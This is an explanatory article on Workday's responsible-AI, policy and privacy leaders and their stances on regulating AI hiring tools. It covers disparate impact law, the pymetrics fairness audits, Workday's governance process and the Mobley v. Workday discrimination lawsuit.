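# Kelly Trindel, Chandler Morse and Barbara Cosgrove: Workday's responsible-AI and policy leaders on regulating AI in hiring

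## Who are the three, and why do their views on AI in hiring matter?

Kelly Trindel, Chandler Morse and Barbara Cosgrove are executives at Workday, a US software company whose products many large employers use to collect and sort job applications. Trindel has led the company's responsible-AI program, Morse its lobbying and public policy, and Cosgrove its privacy work. They have strongly influenced how Workday checks the AI in its hiring products and what the company asks lawmakers to require of anyone who makes or uses such AI.

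### Workday's reach

Workday was founded in 2005 and is based in Pleasanton, California. It sells employers online software for payroll, accounting, staff records, planning and recruitment. In September 2026 Workday (2026) described itself as "the enterprise AI platform for HR, finance, and IT". Employers choose the software, so job seekers who fill in a form on a Workday page may never notice the name. In December 2025 Workday (2025) reported more than 11,000 customer organizations, including over 65% of the Fortune 500.

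All the figures for Workday's share of the job market come from the company, and some count applications while others count job openings. Laufer (2024), in *Workday’s Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, a set of slides for state legislators, put the share at nearly one in four US job applications. By March 2025 the company was claiming one in three, according to FedScoop's *Workday eyes federal expansion*. For openings, Lannin (2023), in *Written Testimony of Josh Lannin*, gave a share of nearly one in four for April 2023, and Workday's *How HR Leaders Can Thrive in a Complicated Job Market* gave about 30% for 2024, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics numbers. The share has probably grown, though the one-in-three claim came with no explanation of how it was calculated.

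Candidates worldwide submitted 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, up 26% from the year before, while customers created 38 million jobs. That is just under a million applications a day, and a little over nine for each job. Many people apply more than once, so the number of applicants is much smaller.

These totals also don't separate storing an application from grading it. Workday's AI includes HiredScore, software from a company it bought, which grades how well candidates fit a job and points out the gaps. Software that scores, ranks or sorts people for decisions such as hiring is called an automated decision tool. By 2026 Workday was also promoting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for recruiting work that it listed as "sourcing, screening, matching, scheduling, and candidate communication".

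Workday's *Trust by Design*, from early 2026, states that the company's AI does not make employment decisions or automatically reject candidates. Even if that is true, the software could still have a lot of influence. A recruiter with three hundred applications and one free afternoon will probably start with the applicants the software grades highest, and may never reach the rest.

### Three careers

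Trindel trained as an experimental psychologist and has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Arlington. From 2010 she analyzed data for investigations at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. By October 2016 she was chief analyst in its research office, and EEOC (2016) listed her specialty as "big data", including employers' use of credit and criminal-record checks. She led an internal EEOC task force on AI, then left for the private sector in 2018 and worked at pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with games. At Workday she started on the corporate affairs team, which deals with governments, and then set up what became the responsible AI program. An older Workday biography lists her as head of machine learning trust, The AI Summit New York as head of responsible AI, and a later Workday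 biography as chief responsible AI officer. That last title was in use by early 2026, when its holder wrote *Trust by Design*.

Morse came to Workday from politics. He studied environmental policy and science, spent two years as a regulatory analyst for the National Association of Home Builders, and then worked for more than thirteen years for Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, first in the House and then in the Senate, where Morse became his chief of staff. He opened Workday's Washington office in late 2018, according to the National Skills Coalition, whose board he has served on. The program for a FedScoop forum in March 2025 listed him as vice president for public policy. By late November 2026, Workday's website listed him as chief corporate affairs officer, a job that covers public policy, government relations and sustainability on three continents.

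Cosgrove has been at Workday much longer than Morse. She joined in 2007 as privacy and security program manager, when the company was small enough that she was, in her words, "in the trenches building everything" (IAPP, *Delivering on privacy, enabling trusted innovation a passion for Workday's Cosgrove*). She has a law degree and had earlier run compliance programs at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente and the software company PeopleSoft. At Workday she became chief security officer and later chief privacy officer. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gave her an award in 2025, credits her with leading the development of Workday's first AI governance program, the internal rules and reviews for its AI. In February 2026 IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, announced her election as its chair and gave her title as chief privacy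 and digital trust officer (IAPP, 2026).

Trindel testified about hiring algorithms at an EEOC meeting on October 13, 2016, but she did so as an EEOC employee, two years before she left the agency. When a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the future of work on October 31, 2023, Workday's witness was Josh Lannin, its vice president of productivity technology, rather than any of the three. Lannin told the senators that Workday strongly supported new regulation of AI for "consequential decisions" such as hiring, promotion and firing, and he cited articles by Trindel, Morse and Cosgrove in his footnotes.

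Those footnotes are representative of the company's advocacy. In a 2026 Workday podcast, Morse described going to officials who are considering AI rules and showing them what the company's responsible-AI program already does. He said Workday's influence was "a little bit stronger than I thought it would be". His team also drafts legislation for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. He cited a federal bill on labor market data and a model state bill on hiring by skills rather than degrees.

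Officials who have never run a hiring system need to hear from someone who has, and Morse may well be right that some early proposals cannot work at scale. But a law that copies a company's existing routine requires little change from that company, and the routine might not be enough to prevent the harms the law is meant to address.

### What the law counts as discrimination

Most arguments about hiring software rest on two ideas from US employment law, which Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook explained around 2020, while Trindel was at pymetrics. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when a recruiter sees a name, guesses that the applicant is Black, and throws away the résumé. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a neutral-looking test or procedure screens out one protected group much more than another, even if nobody intended it. The protected characteristics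 include race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability.

Disparate impact is usually the harder problem with software, because a program can produce it without any information about anyone's race or sex. Suppose an employer's most successful staff are mostly white men, and a developer builds a tool that looks for people like them. Trindel and colleagues warn that such a tool is likely to disadvantage women and non-white candidates unless someone inspects it and removes the bias. *Trust by Design* states that Workday's recruiting tools are not trained on protected characteristics. This is a decent answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but it shows very little about disparate impact, which someone has to check by looking at the tools' results.

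The landmark case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed, Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, began requiring a high school diploma and passing scores on two written tests for jobs outside its lowest-paying department. On the tests, 58% of white people passed, compared with 6% of Black people. The Court ruled against the company, holding that an employer, even one with good intentions, could not keep a requirement that shut out Black workers in this way unless it was related to the job.

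The standard measure of a gap like this is the impact ratio, which is the pass rate of the group that does worst divided by the pass rate of the group that does best. For Duke Power's tests:

6% ÷ 58% ≈ 0.10

A Black test taker was about a tenth as likely to pass as a white one. The disparity was a little less extreme for the diploma requirement. In the 1960 census, 12% of Black men and 34% of white men had finished high school, a ratio of about 0.35.

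Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, seven years after *Griggs*, so the Court didn't apply it in that case, but both of Duke Power's requirements would have failed it by a wide margin. White test takers passed at a rate of 58%, so Black test takers would have needed a pass rate of at least 46.4%.

The rule is only a rough screen. An employer whose procedure falls below 0.8 can defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires, though the procedure may still be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would have worked as well. A procedure can also score above 0.8 while rejecting one group far more often than another. If 95% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio is 0.84, but the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's.

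Tools that give grades are also harder to judge, because somebody has to decide which grades count as passing. For example, a hypothetical tool might give an A to 30% of men and 20% of women, and an A or a B to 70% of men and 63% of women. If recruiters call only the A candidates, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67 and the tool fails. If they also call the B candidates, the ratio is 0.90 and the same software passes, because the employer is using it differently.

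### Who builds the tool, who uses it and who checks it

Duke Power chose two tests made by other firms, the Wonderlic Cognitive Ability Test and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, and the workers sued Duke Power for using them. AI hiring tools involve the same split between the developer, the company that builds the tool, such as Workday, and the deployer, the company that uses it, usually an employer.

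Laufer, a senior policy manager at Workday, told state legislators how the company sees control divided between developers and deployers. Developers know how they designed and trained a tool, but they don't make the consequential decisions and have no insight into the deployer's data or how the deployer has configured the software. Deployers control how they use the tool, make the decisions, and deal with applicants. Workday concludes that both should have legal duties suited to their roles.

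Much of this is sensible. The invented grading tool above passes or fails depending on a choice that only the employer makes, so it would be odd to hold the developer alone responsible for the result. The claim about data is weaker. Workday hosts its customers' recruiting records and publishes statistics from them. It has reported, for instance, that internal candidates make up 6% of applicants at HiredScore customers and get 32% of the jobs. Carl Eschenbach, then Workday's chief executive, told FedScoop in 2025, "We know the context of every interaction on our infrastructure." He was promoting the company's AI at the time, and publishing pooled statistics doesn't mean Workday has permission to study one employer's applicants by race. Still, a developer that can calculate how internal candidates fare across its customers can see somewhat more than the slides suggest.

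The division of responsibility between developers and employers matters because a poor one can leave nobody responsible. An employer can say that it trusted the software, and the developer can say that it never rejected anyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs have sued the developer directly over alleged discrimination by its tools.

The other recurring dispute is about how hiring tools should be checked. An impact assessment is a written review of a tool's purpose, risks and safeguards, which the company may do itself. An independent audit is a test by an outside party. For a tool that grades applicants, an impact assessment might record what the grades are for, what data went into them, how bias could enter, and which person reviews the output. It may include bias testing, which measures whether results differ between protected groups, but the company chooses the test and reports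 the results. An independent auditor would take the results for real or sample applicants, calculate the impact ratios and report them, even if they were unfavorable to the company.

Workday's policy team prefers impact assessments. Laufer calls them "tried-and-true" in her slides, and Morse used nearly the same words in the 2026 podcast. The slides propose duties to assess impact, manage risk, inform deployers and notify the people affected, but they don't include an outside audit. The argument for assessments is that a company can do one early, while a tool is still easy to change, and can cover risks that pass rates would miss. Audits also have a weakness, because a ratio calculated from one employer's applicants may not hold for another's. The objection to relying on assessments alone is that the company is evaluating its own tool.

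Whether outside review answers that objection depends on what the reviewers examine. According to *Trust by Design*, the assessors Schellman and Coalfire have verified Workday's alignment with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary US government guidance on managing AI risks, and its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Both deal with how a company runs its AI work, so a company could earn both without any outsider having calculated the impact ratio of its hiring tools.

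## What did Kelly Trindel argue about hiring algorithms before she joined Workday?

As an EEOC official in 2016, Trindel warned that hiring algorithms could repeat an employer's past discrimination while looking objective. A few years later, at pymetrics, she argued that software could be fairer than recruiters if its developers tested and corrected it first. The two positions are compatible, but her later argument depends on how good the testing is.

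### The 2016 testimony

In *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel*, prepared for the EEOC's October 13, 2016 meeting on "big data" in the workplace, Trindel (2016) explained that employers had begun to combine ordinary personnel records, such as appraisals and attendance, with data from elsewhere, such as social media activity and browsing history. An algorithm searches these data for characteristics associated with success among current or former employees, producing a profile of a good worker that the employer can use to screen applicants. She traced the technique to marketing, where the retailer Target had used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant. She warned that data scientists who moved from marketing into hiring might not know discrimination law.

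Trindel's main worry was that hiring algorithms learn from past managers' decisions about whom to hire and rate highly, and from a programmer's definition of success. She called the result "a high-tech way of replicating past behavior". If the past decisions were biased, the algorithm's recommendations will repeat that bias.

Her example was a Silicon Valley company that wants people who "fit the culture". Its staff are mostly young, single, white or Asian American men. The algorithm might find that successful employees stay very late, prefer free dry cleaning and Friday happy hours to child care and medical benefits, and walk or bike to work. An employer that screens for these traits will probably screen out women, older workers and people of other races, even though it never asks about age, sex or race.

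Something similar could happen with disability. Patterns of social media use are related to mood disorders, so software that links late-night posting to absenteeism could give an employee with a mood disorder a high "absenteeism risk" score. A manager might then pass that person over for development.

Trindel also objected to treating correlations as causes. Employees who live far away may do worse on some measure, but distance itself is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps a long commute makes people leave earlier, or raises their stress. An employer that rejects distant applicants hasn't found the cause, and because where people live differs by race, it may also exclude one racial group more than another. She suggested finding the real cause, selecting on that, and offering flexible work arrangements. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) lists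 both of her concerns, cultural fit and distance from the workplace, among the sources of bias in hiring data.

She then said an employer must understand the products it buys and find out whether they have an adverse impact on any group. If a product does, the employer must have evidence that it is valid, meaning relevant to the job, and look for a less harmful way to use it or a less harmful replacement. She said employers should not simply "trust the math", which she described, borrowing from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, as an opinion formalized in code.

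All of these duties fall on the employer. Vendors got a reminder about the law, and Trindel asked for no new legislation. But an employer can hardly examine a secret algorithm without the vendor's help. Trindel herself went to work for a vendor two years later.

### The case for software

Around 2020, Trindel wrote a chapter on fair hiring technology with Frida Polli, co-founder and chief executive of pymetrics, and Kate Glazebrook, co-founder and chief executive of Applied, a company that hides candidates' identities from the people who score them. The chapter starts with the record of human recruiters. In one well-known experiment, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more interview requests than equivalent résumés with Black-sounding names. Analyses that pool many such experiments show no decline in discrimination against Black applicants since the late 1980s.

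Before an algorithm is used on real applicants, a developer can test it on thousands of people, see which groups fail, and find and change the inputs responsible, which nobody can do with a recruiter's brain. Trindel, Kassir and Bent (2021) examined the legal issues under the federal employment discrimination statute in *Fairness in Algorithmic Employment Selection*.

The argument is sound but limited. An employer can calculate impact ratios for its recruiters too, so software's advantage is that it can be tested early and corrected precisely. But recruiters' bias doesn't show that any particular tool is less biased. Fabris and colleagues say it is still an open question which kinds of algorithmic hiring, if any, improve on low-tech alternatives. All three of the chapter's authors worked for the two companies that it offers as models.

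### How pymetrics built a model

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues give the most detailed public description of the method in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper about an outside audit of the company. The employer first picked high performers in the job, typically 50 to 100 people, who played twelve games adapted from psychological studies. The games could not be won or lost. In the version the auditors saw, the software recorded how people played as 64 numerical features.

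Next, pymetrics used its database of past players to form a comparison group chosen to resemble likely applicants. A machine learning model identified which patterns of play set the high performers apart from this group. Applicants who played like the high performers would get high scores.

Before using the model, pymetrics ran it on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race. Players who scored in the top half usually received a recommendation, and those in the top 30% a strong one. The model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule at both cut-offs. If it failed, the company removed the features behind the gap between groups, or gave them less weight, and tested again.

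Suppose that 58% of men and 42% of women in the test group pass, a ratio of 0.72, and that most of the gap comes from reaction speed in one game. With less weight on speed, the rates might move to 53% and 47%, a ratio of 0.89. The new model passes, though it may be a little worse at identifying the employer's high performers. If pymetrics couldn't find a model that was both accurate and fair enough, it could ask the employer to reconsider which employees it had counted as high performers.

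The model still learned from people who had already succeeded at the company, the practice Trindel had warned about in 2016. Pymetrics then checked whether the model excluded any of the groups it tested for. The standard check covered two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups but not age or disability, both of which came up in her testimony, so a model that favored the way 25-year-olds play the games could have passed. Clients could ask for tests on additional groups.

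### The Northeastern audit

In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University for an outside audit. The contract set the price at $104,465, in three installments, and named Trindel as the company's technical representative. The money went to the university as a grant, and the auditors say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. Pymetrics could review the results for 30 days before publication and have any fixes described in the report, but it could not edit the text. The lead auditor, computer scientist Christo Wilson, also agreed not to take a job with a competitor, according to the team's web page *Algorithm Audits*.

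The auditors asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Does the model use race or sex as an input?
3. Could corrupted or deliberately biased data get an unfair model past the test?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release an unfair model?
5. Do the company's assumptions in preparing the data undermine the test?

The auditors examined eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and one came with the full data from a finished project. Pymetrics chose the sample and said it picked five of the six client notebooks at random. The auditors assumed good faith, but they also watched a data scientist build and release a model. They did not tell the company in advance what tests they would run.

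The code calculated the ratios correctly for all seven groups, and no demographic data went into training. The auditors attacked the system by posing as a dishonest client and supplying doctored data on "high performers", for instance with far too many white men. They never got a biased model past the checks. The software either corrected the bias and produced a model that met the rule, or failed to produce one.

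An insider would have had an easier time, because the software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway, and the production system did not repeat the test. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to complete and a second data scientist had to review. Wilson and colleagues judged this a reasonable protection against negligence and malice. It probably caught honest mistakes, but it depended on the reviewer reading the answers.

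For the question about data preparation, the auditors examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, and demographic groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps and retested the company's model on the improved data. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, so the flaw made little difference at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

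The auditors also trained new models on the improved data, and the two published accounts of the results differ. Four pymetrics employees, including Trindel and Polli, are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. It reports that no alternative outperformed the original model in fairness or prediction. The four auditors, including Wilson and Mislove, also wrote their own report. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes one alternative as the fairest overall, with a significantly higher impact ratio at the 80th percentile. That model recognized 68% of the high performers, compared with 75% for the original. It is debatable whether that is too much accuracy to give up, and the auditors cautioned that the result might not hold for other data. Still, the model is the kind of less harmful alternative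 that Trindel had told employers to look for, and readers of the joint paper would not know about it.

The auditors could not directly check whether the test group resembled real applicants. The group included only people who had applied for jobs with earlier pymetrics clients and had answered an optional survey. Pymetrics supplied some reassuring evidence, including an internal study of about 40,000 people that found similar disclosure rates across groups. It also said it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not examine it.

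### How much the audit covered

Pymetrics passed, but the audit had a long list of exclusions. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They did not test combined groups such as Black women, on the grounds that the EEOC did not treat these as protected categories. They also did not investigate whether the games measure real abilities or predict job performance. Wilson repeated this last point to HR Brew (2022), saying that the company had passed "overall", but on bias, not validity.

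Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compared the pymetrics audit with one that HireVue, a video-interview company, had bought from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA read the documentation for one HireVue assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyze the company's data or models itself. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release. Brookings found the pymetrics audit "much more thorough", but noted that it disclosed no specific bias statistics for finished models.

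That criticism is a little too strong, because both published accounts include a chart of one finished model's impact ratio at a range of cut-offs. But pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects in 2020, and one model's results are very limited evidence about the rest. The Northeastern team also assumed good faith, which Brookings recommends that auditors generally not do. In its favor, the team had other sources of income and had secured the right to publish unfavorable findings.

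### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) re-examined the method with much more data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They used records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily and had no veto over the findings.

With all the applications pooled, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This agrees with pooled results that pymetrics researchers had published earlier. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and a pooled ratio can hide a disparity in one job. For example, two jobs might each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. If the model for the first job recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, and the model for the second recommends 65% and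 55%, the pooled ratio is 0.91, although the first job's ratio is only 0.67.

Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 82, or 10.6%, had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for them. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. The team also tested Black women, a combined group that the 2020 audit had left out, and found that 44% of their applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them.

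Pymetrics apparently knew that it should test each job separately. Wilson and colleagues quote a 2019 company procedure that starts by limiting the data to one position or location, then repeats the analysis for each of the others. So the published research pooled the data, but the written procedure was sound. The company may also have later found problems with some of the 82 models and replaced them, but by then those models would already have scored real people.

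The new findings are consistent with the audit. Wilson's team confirmed that models passed on a test group before release, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened when actual applicants played the games. If those applicants differ from the test group, a model that passed before release can still fail in use. The auditors had pointed out this weakness but could not investigate it. The new findings seriously qualify Trindel's argument. Testing before release can remove the bias that shows up in the test group, but an employer still has to look at its own results.

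Another audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), came in between, after pymetrics had been sold. It covered the software for the city's bias-audit law, but the lead auditor's job was to give an opinion on the company's own assertions about its testing. The current owner, Harver, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment on the 2026 study for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

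The 2026 study also has gaps, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record and many applied outside the United States. Neither research team tested whether the games pick out people who do the job well, which an employer would need to show to defend a low ratio. Pymetrics showed the 2020 auditors a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and the auditors urged it to publish the results.

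## What AI governance did Cosgrove and Trindel build, and what has the Mobley lawsuit shown about it?

Cosgrove applied the methods of Workday's privacy program to AI, and Trindel built a review process for the company's new AI features. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* has so far revealed how Workday arranges its bias testing, but not what the tests found. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

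### Cosgrove's route from privacy to AI

Cosgrove has explained her approach mainly in articles and interviews. It starts with privacy by design, which means deciding, while planning a product, what personal data it needs and how to protect that data. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, made this a legal duty in 2018.

In her May 2023 article *Safeguarding Privacy While Innovating With AI at Workday*, Cosgrove described a privacy practice that Workday also applied to AI. Staff from several teams question whether a feature needs each type of data. They keep asking after collection begins, and delete data that is no longer useful. ML Trust, the AI governance team at the time, worked with Cosgrove's privacy staff on principles, policies and standards.

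She also described writing standards before regulators supplied them. When the GDPR took effect, nobody had approved a way to certify compliance, so Workday used an existing security audit report to show how its controls matched the law. It then helped create a European code of conduct for cloud companies and was the first to certify that it followed the code. Workday also gave customers data sheets on how its AI features work, which they could use in their own impact assessments.

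In a 2024 interview with IAPP, Cosgrove summed up the principles as putting privacy first, safeguarding fairness and trust, and innovating responsibly. She called privacy "a fundamental human right" and warned that AI had not eliminated older problems, such as sending data across borders. She favors risk-based rules, which are stricter for uses that could do more harm. In Workday's 2026 article *Putting Trust First*, the company's chief privacy and digital trust officer (Cosgrove's post) added that fragmented rules slow innovation and that overly broad ones can miss where the risk lies.

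Methods for protecting privacy don't always work for detecting discrimination. Collecting less data about age protects applicants' privacy, but nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants without knowing who is older. Missing age data later became a problem in the lawsuit.

### How a hiring feature goes through Trindel's program

In Workday's webinar *From Risk to Readiness*, Trindel defined responsible AI as bringing AI systems into line with both the law and human values. She divides her program into "four p's": principles, practices, people and public policy. She had set out the practices earlier in techUK's *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* (2024).

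Candidate Skills Match, one of the features at issue in the lawsuit, picks out the skills in a job posting and in a candidate's application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it on or off. This description comes from Workday's answers in the case, which appear in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

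Under the process Trindel described, the product manager for a feature like this would first answer a questionnaire about its intended use, and the answers would set its level of sensitivity. The main concern is risk to people's fundamental rights. Trindel cites hiring as an example of a use with more of this risk, but says that doesn't make it bad. A tool that grades applicants should therefore be rated much more sensitive than one that, say, sorts expense receipts.

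A feature's sensitivity level determines which guidelines apply. Every feature must allow human review of its output, and customers receive a fact sheet on how Workday developed and assessed the feature. A more sensitive feature may also need bias checks, explanations of its results, and monitoring after release. Workday's lawyers directed bias testing of Candidate Skills Match.

Product teams also have "champions", colleagues who know the guidelines and can raise problems early. They resemble the network of regional privacy champions that Cosgrove described the same year in *What Workday Is Doing to Move Global Privacy Forward*. Above them is an advisory board of executives, which in 2024 included the heads of compliance, diversity and technology. The company's general counsel chaired the board then, and by early 2026 Trindel was managing it.

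Accounts of how much the board sees differ slightly. Trindel wrote that the board approves changes to the program and advises on novel issues. Kathy Pham, a Workday vice president for AI, said in TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary* that the executives discuss every AI use case at a high level. According to The Road to Accountable AI's podcast episode *Kelly Trindel* (2025), Trindel's team is part of the legal department but includes data scientists and product experts.

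The outside reviews under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover only how Workday manages AI risk. Workday's own statements are still the only support for its claim that its hiring tools don't harm any protected group.

### What Workday expects of its customers

*Putting Trust First* promotes best practices that Workday developed with the Future of Privacy Forum and other companies. Developers should document what a tool does and its limits, and employers should tell people before the tool evaluates them. Both should test for bias "where appropriate", which is vague enough that each could leave the testing to the other.

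Some customers rely heavily on Workday for compliance. In the webinar with Trindel, the manager who handles the chemical company Dow's relationship with Workday said Dow depends on Workday to follow the rules and make compliant tools available. "We're just not staffed to figure all of that stuff out ourselves," she said, though Dow has its own committee for AI in HR and works with its legal and risk teams. If a company of Dow's size needs this much help, a smaller employer is unlikely to do much checking of its own.

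The best practices call for employers to decide in advance which of an AI agent's steps need a person's approval. Workday also sells controls that limit an agent to the permissions of the worker it acts for. Trindel calls the company's approach "sociotechnical", meaning it considers both how a tool functions and how people use it at work.

In *Trust by Design*, Workday applied the same reasoning to the lawsuit. Trindel wrote in the post that the plaintiffs' claims were false, that customers keep full control of hiring, and that there was "no evidence" that the company's AI harms protected groups. The plaintiffs dispute how much control employers exercise once they turn the software on.

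### Derek Mobley's claims

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and he says he was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have hinted at his race.

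Mobley's hundred rejections don't prove much by themselves. Employers using Workday made about 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance, the probability of a hundred rejections in a row would be well under one in a thousand. But it would be about 37% if he applied for sought-after jobs with a 1% chance each. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

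They also had to explain why they were suing a software company that doesn't hire anyone on its customers' behalf. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint, and Mobley filed an amended one. The EEOC filed a brief supporting his claims, which was unusual because the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

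In 2024 Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed over part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, and the software was "participating in the decision-making process" instead of just applying the employer's criteria.

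At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that the software works this way. But it meant Workday could not get the case dismissed merely because someone else made the final decision.

### The nationwide age claim

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a lawsuit that people with similar claims must sign up to join. The group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations", in the order's words.

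Workday argued that the group had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, whose labels run from "strong" to "low", and wrote that Workday had not explained why this didn't count as recommending or assessing applicants. She added that even if the software cannot reject anyone automatically, it can still take part in the decision. The complaint also quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (To disposition a candidate is to record an outcome, which is often a rejection.)

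The complaint also alleged that Workday's tools connect to pymetrics assessments and learn from an employer's existing staff. Workday's lawyers replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

Lin applied a low standard because the order mainly let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Workday estimated that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, and Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave them uninformed. In July 2025 Workday failed to shrink the group, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

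In January 2026, two days before their request for a class action was due, the plaintiffs' lawyers had still not demanded records from any of Workday's customers, although they had held a customer list since October. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that this was "an important case" and questioned whether the lawyers were fit to lead it.

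### The fight over Workday's bias tests

By spring the plaintiffs were seeking Workday's bias tests, including the code, data and results, and its customers' applicant records. This evidence could show how the tools treat different groups. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

She held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The plaintiffs had argued that the tests were facts. They said that data scientists had written the code and regulations had dictated how to test, so adding a lawyer could not make ordinary technical work privileged.

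*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains why Beeler disagreed. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and that nobody had submitted the data to a regulator. It had also restricted access to people who needed the tests to give legal advice.

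The lawyers' selection of the data mattered most. Suppose a lawyer takes 5,000 applications for warehouse jobs and compares the scores of people over and under 40. Each application is a fact, but the choice of job and age groups may reveal where the lawyer thinks the company is at risk. Beeler relied on a 2004 ruling that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's decisions about how to organize and analyze them. As Favro points out in *AI Governance*, she did accept that the tests had some value as evidence.

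The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* lists their three grounds:

1. Workday had promoted its bias testing to the public in an "AI Fact Sheet".
2. It had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024.
3. It had disclosed 2023 test data for Spotlight, a HiredScore tool that measures how well candidates match a job, to an outside auditor.

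The first ground concerns the contrast between Workday's public assurances and its secrecy in court. A party generally cannot use privileged material to support its case while hiding it from the other side. Beeler found that Workday hadn't done this, because it had only mentioned outside the lawsuit that the testing existed. If Workday argued in court that the tests show its tools are fair, it could lose the privilege.

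The ruling may be legally correct, but it is awkward for Workday's account of its governance. In June 2026 the company told Reuters that it tests products "as part of our Responsible AI program" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A few weeks earlier it had persuaded a judge that it ran its tests to get legal advice, not for business purposes. Both statements could be true if Workday runs separate tests for each purpose, or if its lawyers tell engineers what to fix without showing them the results. But engineers who can't see the results will find it harder to correct the tool. The accounts of the order don't mention Trindel or describe her team's part in the tests.

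Outsiders also cannot check the statement in *Trust by Design* that there is "no evidence" of harm, because only Workday and its advisers can see the tests, which are the most obvious place to look for such evidence.

### Why the customers' records stayed out of reach

Workday stores its customers' applicant records, but a company has to hand over another party's data only if it legally controls it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that customers own their data under Workday's contracts. The contracts let Workday disclose data when the law requires it, but customers can go to court to stop it. Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the records on demand, so the plaintiffs could not get them through Workday.

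That left the plaintiffs to approach employers one by one, and some of those employers told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement. The contracts protect applicants' privacy and employers' business information, but they also make it very hard to study one tool across many employers, which a disparate impact claim requires.

Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its workforce and documents about its compliance as a federal contractor, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. These may show what Workday knew about possible disparities in its own hiring, but they can't show what happened to applicants elsewhere. On June 24 Lin upheld Beeler's decision and called it "well-reasoned".

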